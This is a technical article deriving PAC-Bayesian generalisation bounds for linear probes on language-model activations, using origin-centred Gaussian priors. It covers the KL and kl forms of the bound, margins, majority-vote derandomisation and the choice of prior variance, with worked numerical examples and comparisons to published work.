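# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for linear probes with origin-centred Gaussian priors

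## What a probe bound promises

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a neural network's activations, usually to learn whether they encode some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. A probe can make far fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the error rate on new examples, computed from the training examples and a measure of the probe's complexity. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") measure complexity by how far training has moved the probe's weights from a distribution fixed in advance. For linear classifiers, this distribution is usually a Gaussian centred at the origin.

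### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector x of d numbers, called activations, for each token position. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, d is 8,192. A linear probe has a weight vector w of the same dimension as x and predicts the label y = +1 when w·x is positive and y = −1 otherwise. Appending a 1 to every x allows for a constant offset. To give a whole prompt a single label, a common method is to average the activations over positions and use the average as x. Training the probe changes only w and leaves the language model fixed.

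Most probes come from logistic regression. Given m labelled examples, it picks the w that minimises the average of ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), usually plus a penalty on the squared length of w. The first term falls as w·x moves further to the correct side of zero. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which looks for signs of a model's mistakes before the model answers, uses this method. Another method needs less compute because it involves no optimisation. It sets w to the mean activation of the positive class minus the mean activation of the negative class. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses both kinds of probe to detect deception.

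Probing began as a research tool. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to studies from 2015 that tested word embeddings for grammatical and semantic properties. By 2026 it had also become a safety measure in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag cyber-offensive prompts to Google's model. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation, and these probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model doing the same screening. Bounds for linear probes cover the paper's linear baseline but not the selected design, which puts a small neural network and an attention mechanism before the final score. Other work from 2026 uses probes to detect hallucinations (*Detection Without Correction*, 2026) or to audit models for demographic bias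 (Hai and Li, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, 2026).

### Why a perfect training score can mean nothing

If the number of dimensions d exceeds the number of examples m, and the m activation vectors are linearly independent, as noisy real vectors generally are, then the m equations w·x = y have a solution for any choice of labels. A linear probe can therefore fit coin flips as perfectly as it fits the true labels. Belinkov describes a check for this kind of memorisation by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which retrains the probe on randomised labels and compares its accuracy with its accuracy on the real task. Linear probes tended to do better on this check than non-linear ones, but they can still memorise any set of labels when d exceeds m and the vectors are independent.

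Some probes are well within this regime. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained honesty probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 340 negative examples and as few as one positive example. This is less of a worry when there are many examples. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that if the activations carry no information about the labels, a probe whose weights hold B bits can beat chance on its m training examples by at most order √(B/m).

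A probe with zero training error can also generalise well. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) reports linear probes trained with 20 examples per class on image features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Training error was zero on both CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Test error was 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and 19.8% on CIFAR-100. Kramár and colleagues saw at most mild overfitting on their validation sets, even after 1,000 passes over the training data. Training error alone therefore cannot distinguish probes that generalise well from those that don't, so a bound has to use other information too.

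The prior expresses a preference among classifiers, fixed before the data arrive. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why such a preference is unavoidable with an example in arithmetic modulo 19. The observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 fit both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, but the linear rule gives f(0) = 0 and the cubic gives f(0) = 9. Since both rules fit equally well, a preference for the linear one must come from something other than the observations.

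### Risk, prior and posterior

The risk R(w) of a probe is its expected error rate on new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. The training error R̂(w) is the fraction of the m training examples that the probe gets wrong. The generalisation gap is R(w) − R̂(w).

PAC-Bayesian theory works with distributions over weight vectors. The prior P is a distribution that does not depend on the examples used in the bound, and the posterior Q is any distribution chosen after seeing them. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the theorem does not use Bayes' rule. Q can be a Gaussian centred on weights fitted by logistic regression, with a width picked by hand. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) likewise describes its posteriors as the result of optimisation "rather than epistemic belief updates". P need not express anyone's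 belief about good weights either, because the bound is valid even if a badly chosen prior makes it weak.

The randomised probe, also known as the Gibbs classifier, draws a fresh w from Q for each input and predicts the sign of w·x. R(Q) and R̂(Q) denote the averages of R(w) and R̂(w) over draws from Q. The theorem bounds R(Q), so its guarantee is about the average hypothesis. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that such a guarantee is less specific than one about the single hypothesis that a randomised algorithm returns.

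The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(q(w)/p(w))],

where q and p are the densities of Q and P, and E_Q is the average over draws from Q. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If Q is simply P cut down to a region that held one thousandth of P's probability, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Shrink the region towards a single point and, for a continuous prior such as a Gaussian, the divergence grows without limit. This is why the probe has to be randomised: one exact weight vector would cost infinitely many nats. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoid the problem by rounding the trainable weights of their judges (language models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe) to a finite set of values. Each setting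 then has positive prior probability and a finite cost.

### The theorem in two forms

Let the m examples be independent draws from one distribution, fix P, and choose a failure probability δ, say 0.05. David McAllester proved the original theorem in the late 1990s. In a common modern version, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ].

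Matthias Seeger and John Langford found a tighter form, and Andreas Maurer later improved its constant. Under the same conditions, every Q satisfies

kl(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

The lower-case kl is the divergence between two biased coins:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The upper limit on the risk is the largest p for which kl(R̂(Q), p) does not exceed the right-hand side. This p generally has no closed formula, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same inversion in *Escaping Parameter Space* to certify classifiers on held-out examples.

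Some numbers show how much the choice of form matters. Take m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 50 nats. With zero training error, the square-root form limits the risk to 17.3% and the kl form to 5.6%. With 10% training error, the limits are 27.3% and 23.0%. The kl form gains most near zero error, where its limit shrinks roughly like 1/m while the square-root form shrinks like 1/√m. Probes often fit their training data almost perfectly, so there seems to be little reason to report the square-root form except that it is easier to read. (The noise in Q does tend to push R̂(Q) above the training error of the fitted weights, which eats into the advantage.)

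Either form of the bound becomes vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing better than guessing, if the divergence is large enough. On a balanced two-class task with m = 1,000 and zero training error, the square-root limit reaches 50% at about 490 nats and the kl limit at about 686.

Constants vary a little between papers, but differences of this size hardly matter next to the divergence. Lamb and colleagues have 2 + √(2m) where the kl form above has 2√m, which makes their logarithmic term 0.3 nats smaller at m = 1,000. They also minimise over an extra parameter instead of inverting kl, but both procedures give the same value.

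The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the training set. If many people each drew 1,000 examples and computed the bound with δ = 0.05, the bound would fail for at most about one in twenty of them. This does not mean that the bound has a 95% probability of holding for a particular trained probe.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof of the kl form takes three steps. It uses the function f(w) = m kl(R̂(w), R(w)), which is large when the training error of w is far from its risk.

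The opening step is a change of measure. For any Q,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f)].

The inequality follows from E_P[exp(f)] being at least E_Q[(p/q) exp(f)] if we take logarithms and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It lets us replace an average over Q, which depends on the data, with an average over P, which does not, by adding the divergence to the bound.

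The next step is to bound the average of exp(f) over training sets. For a fixed weight vector w with risk R, the number of training errors k follows a binomial distribution, so k errors have probability C(m, k) Rᵏ(1 − R)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, where C(m, k) counts the ways to choose k examples out of m. The value of exp(f) is (k/m)ᵏ(1 − k/m)ᵐ⁻ᵏ divided by Rᵏ(1 − R)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. The unknown R cancels when the two are multiplied, so the average is a sum of m + 1 binomial probabilities, each at most 1, and is therefore at most m + 1. A more careful calculation by Maurer tightens this to 2√m. Because P does not depend on the training set, one can average over w from P and over training sets in either order, so the mean of E_P[exp(f)] over training sets is also at most 2√m. This step fails if P was chosen using the training examples.

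By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ, so E_P[exp(f)] is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this into the change of measure and dividing by m bounds the average of kl(R̂(w), R(w)) over Q. Since kl is convex, kl(R̂(Q), R(Q)) is no larger than that average, and the theorem follows. The same steps with 2(m − 1)(R(w) − R̂(w))² in place of f give the square-root form.

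### One guarantee for every posterior

The proof uses Q only in the change of measure and the convexity step, and both hold for every Q. The bound can fail only on the event in Markov's inequality, which depends on P and the training set but not on Q. That event has probability at most δ, and outside it the bound holds for all posteriors Q at once.

In practice, someone can train a probe, try a hundred noise levels and ten penalty strengths, compute the bound for every combination, and report the smallest value with no correction for the number of attempts. Held-out certificates do need a correction for this kind of selection. Göring and colleagues choose among several classifiers on the same held-out examples, so their bound includes the logarithm of the number of candidates. A PAC-Bayesian bound also needs a correction when someone tries several priors and keeps the best one, or tries several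 layers, since each layer supplies different activations and so has its own bad event.

### Published bounds for probes

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) credits Langford and Shawe-Taylor with the PAC-Bayesian bound for linear classifiers that uses a Gaussian prior centred at the origin and a Gaussian posterior centred at w. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) uses the same prior and posterior. As of December 2026, no published paper appears to compute this exact bound for a probe on a language model's activations. The nearest precedent is the CLIP experiment in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, which centres the prior on the probe's random initial weights rather than the origin. The resulting upper bounds on the error rate are 2.591 for CIFAR-10 and 3.715 for CIFAR-100, which are uninformative because an error rate cannot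 exceed 1.

Related work has other limitations. *PACTran* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022) places an origin-centred Gaussian prior on a linear layer over frozen features, but it uses the bound to rank pretrained models and drops the constant term, so its scores are not guarantees. Hai and Li prove a bound for linear probes on language-model activations that depends on the length of w and the spread of the activations. They test how fast the generalisation gap shrinks with m, but do not calculate the bound's value. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tests a different type of bound on a classification layer over a language model.

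*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far the accuracy of a trained probe on text representations can fall short of the best possible probe's. Its upper limit of 0.039, for 65,536 examples and 4,096 dimensions, rests on a miscount of the probes that a computer can store. The paper uses 2³² × 4,097, but 4,097 weights of 32 bits each allow 2^(32 × 4,097) different probes. With the correct count, the same formula gives about 1.67, which is vacuous because accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

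## Deriving the bound for a linear probe

The theorem's bound depends on the posterior's divergence from the prior and on the average training error of weight vectors drawn from the posterior. Most models have no simple formula for either, but a linear probe has exact formulas for both if its prior and posterior are Gaussians of the same width. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues chose Gaussians in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (2009) because these formulas make random sampling unnecessary.

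### The divergence between the two Gaussians

Let ŵ be the trained weight vector w divided by its length. Under the prior P = N(0, I), the d weights are independent standard normal variables. The posterior Q = N(μŵ, I) has the same covariance, but its mean is at distance μ from the origin in the direction of w. The weight-to-noise ratio r is the length of the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation, so here r = μ. The posterior uses only the direction of w because multiplying w by a positive number never changes the sign of w·x.

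N(0, I) looks the same from every direction, so one can rotate the axes until the first of them lies along ŵ. P and Q then agree exactly on the other d − 1 coordinates, which contribute nothing to the divergence. On the first coordinate, z, the prior is N(0, 1) and the posterior is N(μ, 1). The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

−(z − μ)²/2 + z²/2 = μz − μ²/2.

Under Q the average of z is μ, so

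KL(Q‖P) = μ² − μ²/2 = μ²/2 = r²/2.

A ratio of 10 therefore gives 50 nats, whether the activations have ten dimensions or ten thousand. (If the two Gaussians had different widths, the other coordinates would contribute as well.)

*PAC-Bayes & Margins* (Langford and Shawe-Taylor, 2002) proves that the Gaussians N(0, λI) are the only rotationally symmetric distributions that draw each weight independently. This supports using an origin-centred Gaussian prior, because someone who wants independent weights and has no reason to favour any direction in activation space has only the variance λ left to choose.

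### The error of the randomised probe

Now draw a weight vector v from Q and apply it to an example with activations x and label y. Write v = rŵ + u, where u is a draw from N(0, I). Then

y v·x = r y ŵ·x + y u·x.

The noise term u·x is a sum of independent normal variables, each multiplied by one entry of x. It is therefore normal too, with mean 0 and variance equal to the sum of the squared entries, ‖x‖². So y v·x is normal with mean r y ŵ·x and standard deviation ‖x‖. The mean divided by the standard deviation is rγ, where γ = y ŵ·x/‖x‖ is the normalised margin, the label times the cosine of the angle between w and x. The probe errs when y v·x falls below zero, which has probability

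Φ(−rγ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. (Germain and colleagues use Φ for the probability of being above a, so their formula has no minus sign. Copying it into software that uses the usual convention would swap errors and successes.)

An example on the decision boundary has γ = 0, and the randomised probe misclassifies it half the time. The error probability falls to 15.9% at rγ = 1, 2.3% at rγ = 2 and 0.1% at rγ = 3. An example that w itself misclassifies has a negative margin, so its error probability is above one half. At rγ = −1 it is 84.1%.

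The training error of the randomised probe is the average of these probabilities over the m training examples:

R̂(Q) = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(−rγᵢ).

Computing R̂(Q) takes one dot product and two vector lengths per example. R̂(Q) is a smoothed version of the ordinary training error R̂(w). As r grows, the noise matters less and R̂(Q) approaches R̂(w), provided no example lies exactly on the decision boundary.

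### Choosing the weight-to-noise ratio

Putting both formulas into the kl form of the theorem gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every direction ŵ and every r > 0 satisfy

kl( (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(−rγᵢ), R(Q) ) ≤ ( r²/2 + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

A larger r lowers the training error on the left if most margins are positive, but raises the divergence on the right. Suppose m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and every training example has a normalised margin of 0.2. At r = 5 the divergence is 12.5 nats, but the randomised probe misclassifies 15.9% of the training examples, and the upper limit on its risk is 23.9%. At r = 20 it makes almost no training errors, but the divergence is 200 nats and the limit is 18.7%. The limit is lowest near r = 12, where it is 10.3%.

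Like any choice of posterior, this search needs no correction. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, suggests a binary search over a range such as 1 to 100. The limit can have several local minima as r varies, but Langford found only one for support vector machines (linear classifiers trained to have wide margins) on reasonable datasets. For a probe, a fine grid of values is just as easy, since the margins need computing only once, and it doesn't rely on there being a single minimum.

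### Why wide margins help and the dimension drops out

If every training example has a normalised margin of at least θ, setting r = 3/θ keeps the training error of the randomised probe at or below about 0.1% and gives a divergence of 9/(2θ²) nats. For large m, the limit on the risk is roughly 9/(2θ²m). Langford and Shawe-Taylor give this approximation for their own bound. Halving the margins therefore has about the same effect as discarding three quarters of the data. In the example above, margins of 0.1 instead of 0.2 would raise the best limit from 10.3% to 24.7%.

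*On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives a more intuitive reason. When the margin is wide, a large and varied set of classifiers makes almost the same predictions as the trained one. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to overlap strongly with the prior.

The dimension d does not appear in the bound, although the posterior's noise vector u gets longer as d grows. With d = 8,192, as in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, u has a length of about √8,192 ≈ 90. At r = 12, it is more than seven times as long as the vector it perturbs, so a draw v points in an almost random direction. But u affects the prediction on x only through its component along x, which has a standard deviation of 1 in any dimension.

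The dimension can still affect the bound indirectly through the margins, as Langford and Shawe-Taylor note. Adding features to which the probe gives zero weight leaves w·x unchanged but makes x longer, so every margin shrinks. If the added features double ‖x‖², they divide the margins by √2, and the divergence has to double to keep the training error the same.

A probe that has memorised its labels can have margins too small for a useful bound. If m activation vectors are at right angles to one another, which is possible whenever d is at least m, and their labels are arbitrary, the weight vector given by the sum of yᵢxᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ classifies all of them correctly, each with a normalised margin of exactly 1/√m. No other weight vector has a larger minimum margin. With 1,000 examples the margins are about 0.032, and the bound for this probe is above 50% for every r. Wider margins require activations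 with the same label to share a component along ŵ (or along −ŵ for the negative class).

Langford and Shawe-Taylor's 2002 paper differs from this derivation in its posterior, which is the prior restricted to weight vectors whose component along ŵ is at least μ. The posterior's divergence from the prior is −ln Φ(−μ), the negative logarithm of the prior probability of that region. At μ = 12 this is 75.4 nats, slightly more than the 72 for the shifted Gaussian. Later papers often credit the 2002 paper with the shifted Gaussian, but that version, with its exact error formula, appears in Langford's tutorial. The 2002 paper's main contribution was a much better margin bound than earlier ones. It removed a factor of (ln m)² from the number of examples needed and reduced the leading constant from 1,000 in an earlier bound to 9 or 18.

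### From the randomised probe to the one in use

So far the guarantee applies to the randomised probe, which almost nobody would deploy because it can give different answers for the same prompt. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medical diagnosis, where a patient needs a single reproducible answer.

The simplest way to get a bound for the fixed probe w is through a majority vote. Each weight vector v in the posterior votes on the label of a given x with the sign of v·x. The score v·x is normal with mean r ŵ·x, so more than half of the votes have the same sign as w·x, and the majority always agrees with w. Germain and colleagues note that this holds for any posterior symmetric about w, including Gaussians of any width.

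If w misclassifies an example, then at least half of the posterior misclassifies it too. In the formula, γ ≤ 0 implies Φ(−rγ) ≥ 1/2. The error of w on any example, which is 0 or 1, is therefore at most 2Φ(−rγ), and averaging over new examples gives

R(w) ≤ 2R(Q).

Doubling the limit on R(Q) gives a limit on the risk of w, the probe in use. With 1,000 examples and margins of 0.2, the limit rises from 10.3% to 20.6%. With margins of 0.1, it rises from 24.7% to 49.4%, which is barely better than guessing on a balanced task. On such a task, the limit for the randomised probe must be below 25% to guarantee that w does better than guessing.

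The factor of two is often larger than necessary. When r is large, the randomised probe and w make nearly the same mistakes, so the ratio between their risks is close to 1. In *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) describe the opposite extreme, where every voter is only slightly better than chance on every example, and the vote can be perfect while the doubled bound is close to 1. For a probe, this happens when all the margins are positive but r is small.

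They also study a tighter relation, called the C-bound, which uses how often two independent draws from the posterior disagree. If D is the rate of disagreement on new examples and R(Q) is below one half, then

R(w) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R(Q))²/(1 − 2D).

Suppose the randomised probe has a 40% chance of error on every example. Two draws then disagree with probability D = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the C-bound gives 1 − 0.04/0.04 = 0, which is correct. Doubling the error rate gives 80%. However, D also refers to new examples, so it needs its own bound. Since D involves pairs of weight vectors, the divergence in that bound is r² instead of r²/2. The C-bound may not be tighter than doubling for a typical probe, but trying it takes little computation because D also has an exact formula in the margins.

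Another option is to draw v once from the posterior and deploy it. Bastian and colleagues review bounds for this case, known as disintegrated bounds, which replace the average log-ratio of densities with its value at the vector drawn. For the two Gaussians here, that value is r²/2 + rz, where z is the component of the noise along ŵ, so a typical draw adds or subtracts about r nats. The bound has no factor of two, but it applies to v rather than w, and these vectors are very different at r = 12 in 8,192 dimensions. The guarantee also no longer holds if v is drawn repeatedly until a good one turns up.

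### The margin argument

A stricter count of training errors avoids the doubling. For a threshold θ, let R̂_θ(w) be the fraction of training examples with a normalised margin below θ. This counts an example as an error if w classifies it correctly but with a margin below θ. Small changes to the weights then cannot cause an example counted as correct to be misclassified, which links the randomised probe to the fixed one.

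Langford and Shawe-Taylor prove a bound of this type. For any small extra error rate ε, let a be the number for which Φ(−a) = ε. Then

kl(R̂_θ(w) + ε, R(w) − ε) ≤ ( −ln Φ(−2a/θ) + 2 ln((m + 1)/δ) ) / m.

The factor of 2 in 2a/θ arises because the noise may use up only half of the margin. This doubles the required r and so roughly quadruples the divergence. The logarithmic term also doubles, because the bound has to hold over a grid of thresholds. In *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds*, McAllester (2003) explicitly solved the optimisation that this bound leaves to the user. The solution allowed a comparison with older margin bounds based on other methods, and the PAC-Bayesian bounds were significantly tighter.

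Many later papers use a more general version from Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. It applies to any predictor with real-valued outputs. For a probe with a single score, it requires a noise distribution that, with probability at least one half, changes the score by less than θ/2 on every possible input at once. (The original condition is θ/4 for each output, because the gap between two outputs can move by twice as much as either.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

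R(w) ≤ R̂_θ(w) + 4√[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ].

The proof keeps only the draws that change every score by less than θ/2. These make up at least half of the posterior, and a short calculation shows that the divergence of this part is at most 2(KL(Q‖P) + 1). If w errs on a new input, every remaining draw has a margin of at most θ/2 on that input. If a remaining draw has a margin of at most θ/2 on a training example, w has a margin of at most θ on that example. Applying the square-root theorem to the event "margin at most θ/2" therefore bounds the error rate of w by the fraction of training examples on which w has a margin of at most θ, plus the square-root term. The constant 4 comes from the factor in the paper's starting version of the theorem and the increase in the divergence.

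This version is a poor choice for calculating a probe's bound. With m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and no training margin below the threshold, the bound is below 50% only if the divergence is less than about 4 nats. Requiring the change in score to be small for every possible input loosens the bound even more. For some input of unit length, the change in score equals the full length of the noise vector, not just its component along a typical x. If w has unit length, the noise can then have a standard deviation of only about θ/(2√d), and the divergence is 2d/θ² nats. With θ = 0.2 and d = 8,192, this is 409,600 nats, compared with 72 at the best r in the earlier example. The bound now depends on the dimension because of this step in the proof, not because of the probe itself. The same step makes Neyshabur and colleagues' bound for neural networks depend on the width of the layers.

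The margin bound of Langford and Shawe-Taylor avoids this problem because it requires the noise to be small only for most draws on each input separately. With 1,000 examples and margins of 0.2, its best value is about 29%, worse than the 20.6% from doubling. It does better when the probe makes many training errors and m is large. If a probe misclassifies 15% of its training examples, the doubled limit cannot fall below about 30% however large m is, while the margin limit can approach 15% when few examples lie close to the boundary. Doubling therefore looks like the better default for probes that fit their data almost perfectly. For noisy tasks with plenty of data, it makes sense to calculate both and, if reporting the smaller, to split δ between them.

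### Training a probe by minimising its bound

Since the bound holds for every direction, one can also choose the direction that makes it smallest. This was the main contribution of Germain and colleagues in 2009, alongside a general theorem that yields the earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds as special cases. One of these, due to Olivier Catoni, has a constant C that the user fixes in advance. Minimising it is the same as choosing w to minimise

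C Σᵢ Φ(−yᵢ w·xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖) + ½‖w‖².

Here the length of w does matter, because it plays the role of r. The second term, the divergence, is also the usual penalty on squared length in logistic regression and support vector machines. Unlike logistic loss, which grows without limit as an example moves further to the wrong side of the boundary, Φ levels off at 1, so a few badly misclassified examples have less influence on the result.

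However, the objective is not convex and can have several local minima, so Germain and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10 random starting points for small C and from 100 for large C. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* reports that replacing Φ with a straight line for points on the wrong side of the boundary makes the objective convex and gives equally accurate classifiers in much less time.

A classifier with a smaller bound can have a higher test error. In one task, Germain and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from eights using 500 examples. When they minimised the kl bound directly, they obtained a bound of 19.1% for the randomised classifier, and the fixed classifier had a test error of 1.5%. When they instead used the objective above and chose C by cross-validation, the bound rose to 26.2% but the test error was 0.6%. The difference in test error was not statistically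 significant, but across their datasets, minimising the bound with an origin-centred prior was generally the less accurate method. For probes, it seems sensible to train in the ordinary way and compute the bound afterwards, searching over r, as Germain and colleagues did for their comparison methods.

### Offsets and more than two classes

The derivation assumes that the decision boundary passes through the origin. Langford's tutorial explicitly leaves out classifiers of the form w·x + b. The 1 appended to every x to allow for an offset can be any other constant c, with b/c as its weight. The bound then applies unchanged, with the normalised margin

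γ = y(w·x + b) / ( √(‖w‖² + b²/c²) · √(‖x‖² + c²) ).

The choice of c can greatly affect the bound, although it does not change what the probe can represent. Suppose the activations have length 100, w has length 1 and b is 50. The usual choice, c = 1, gives a denominator of about 5,000. With c = 100 it is about 158, so the margins are more than 30 times as wide, and the divergence needed for the same training error is about 1,000 times smaller. If all activations have similar lengths, setting c to that length always gives margins within a factor of √2 of the best possible. c must be chosen without using the training set because it is effectively part of the prior, making b a draw from N(0, c²).

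For a probe with K classes, there is one weight vector per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. With independent unit noise on every weight, the divergence is half the sum of the squared lengths of the K mean vectors. The probability of error on an example no longer reduces to a single value of Φ, but it takes only a one-dimensional integral. If sₖ is the mean score of class k divided by ‖x‖, then the probability of a correct answer is

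∫ φ(t) Πⱼ Φ(t + s_y − sⱼ) dt,

where φ is the standard normal density and the product runs over all classes j other than the true one, y. The class with the highest mean score is also the most probable winner under the noise, so the vote still agrees with the fixed probe. The factor of two survives as well. When the vote is wrong, some other class is at least as probable as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most one half.

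## Choosing the prior variance

The derivation above used a variance of 1 for both the prior and the posterior. Most papers write the prior as N(0, σ_P² I) and let the user choose σ_P. For a neural network, a bad choice can make the bound useless. For a linear probe judged by its error rate, the smallest attainable bound is the same for every σ_P, and the user can even choose σ_P after seeing the training data.

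### Why the scale cancels out

The sign of v·x does not depend on the length of v, so R(v) and R̂(v) depend only on the direction of v. Dividing every weight vector by σ_P turns the prior N(0, σ_P² I) into N(0, I) and any posterior Q into a distribution Q′ with the same error rates. The divergence between posterior and prior also stays the same, because the rescaling multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Q therefore gives the same bound under the original prior as Q′ gives under N(0, I), so the best bounds for the two priors are equal.

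Choosing σ_P after seeing the data is harmless for a related reason. The theorem can fail only when E_P[exp(f)] exceeds 2√m/δ, where f(v) = m kl(R̂(v), R(v)). If u is a draw from N(0, I), then σ_P u is a draw from the prior, and f(σ_P u) = f(u). So E_P[exp(f)] has the same value for every σ_P, and the theorem can fail only on the same event, of probability at most δ, whichever variance is chosen. The usual correction for trying several priors, a union bound that adds up their failure probabilities, is unnecessary here because it would count this event once for each variance.

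Networks with ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z, have many symmetries of this kind. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but can greatly increase the divergence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) searches over such rescalings for the smallest divergence. On image classifiers, this typically reduced the divergence by a factor of about four and the bound by a factor of about two, and it made some vacuous bounds informative. A probe has only one scale to adjust, so a formula can replace the search.

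### When the prior and posterior variances differ

The cancellation requires the posterior's mean and noise to scale together. Someone might instead keep the trained weights as they are, find by experiment how much noise s they tolerate, and compare the result with N(0, I). For a posterior N(w, s² I), the divergence from N(0, σ_P² I) is

KL(Q‖P) = ½[ d( s²/σ_P² − 1 − ln(s²/σ_P²) ) + ‖w‖²/σ_P² ].

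The last term is the penalty for moving the mean. The expression in round brackets is the penalty for a mismatch in width, which is zero when s = σ_P. This expression is multiplied by d, so even a small mismatch adds a large penalty when there are thousands of dimensions.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ_P² to zero gives the best prior variance for this posterior:

σ_P² = s² + ‖w‖²/d.

This is the average squared weight under the posterior. Substituting it into the divergence, with r = ‖w‖/s, leaves

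KL(Q‖P) = (d/2) ln(1 + r²/d).

The table shows the effect of other choices for d = 4,096 and r = 21. The last column is the upper limit on the risk of the randomised probe with m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and zero training error.

| σ_P²/s² | Divergence (nats) | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,069 | 65.9% |
| 1 | 220.5 | 20.4% |
| 1.1 | 209.5 | 19.5% |
| 2 | 506 | 40.1% |
| 10 | 2,894 | 94.5% |

The exact optimum is at a prior-to-posterior variance ratio of 1.108, where the divergence is 209.4 nats. Equal variances, as in the previous section, give a divergence only 11 nats higher. When r² is much smaller than d, the optimal divergence is about r⁴/(4d) nats below the equal-variance value of r²/2, which is usually too small a difference to matter.

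For the error rate of a probe, one can avoid the poor values in the table by rescaling the posterior until the ratio is right or, equivalently, by choosing σ_P to suit the posterior. Neither requires a correction. With a prior variance of 1, the optimum in this example has noise s = 0.95 and a mean of length 19.95.

*Dimensionality Dependent PAC-Bayes Margin Bound* (Jin and Wang, 2012) proves a bound with this divergence, (d/2) ln(1 + r²/d), that holds for every r and every direction at once. The divergence is always below the r²/2 version and approaches it as d grows. The difference is large when d is small. With 64 features and r = 1,000, the logarithmic version is 309 nats and the quadratic one is 500,000. A user with few features and many examples can therefore make the noise so small that the randomised probe behaves almost exactly like the fixed one. In this case, Jin and Wang also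 reduce the factor of two between the two probes' risks to a factor close to 1, provided that few random draws have margins near zero.

They compared the bounds on 12 standard datasets, using support vector machines with polynomial kernels. The logarithmic version was significantly tighter on the eight datasets with more than 2,000 examples. On the four with fewer than 1,000, the improvement was smaller and no bound seemed useful in practice. Probes on language models usually have thousands of dimensions, so the improvement for them should be modest, like the 11 nats above, unless someone first reduces the number of features.

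Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds if one computes the divergence after discarding information that has no effect on predictions. For a probe without a fixed offset, that information is the length of v. At d = 4,096 and r = 21, discarding it would reduce the divergence by less than a tenth of a nat beyond what the optimal prior variance achieves, so refining the treatment of scale further would gain practically nothing.

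### Losses and offsets that depend on scale

The argument fails when multiplying the weights by a positive number changes the quantity being bounded. Cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, is an example. If x has length 100 and v is drawn from N(0, I), the score v·x has a standard deviation of 100 and the average cross-entropy is about 40 nats, compared with 0.69 for always predicting a probability of one half. Making σ_P ten times smaller reduces the average to about 4. The bound can therefore fail on different samples for different values of σ_P, so choosing σ_P using the data requires a correction.

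Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, but the usual forms of the theorem need a loss between 0 and 1. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, tried two earlier bounds for unbounded losses on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The bounds were 5.17 and 5.08, both well above the untrained network's test loss of 2.30. Their own bound replaces a single worst-case constant with one that depends on the prior variance, and accounts for training the variance and the posterior on the same examples.

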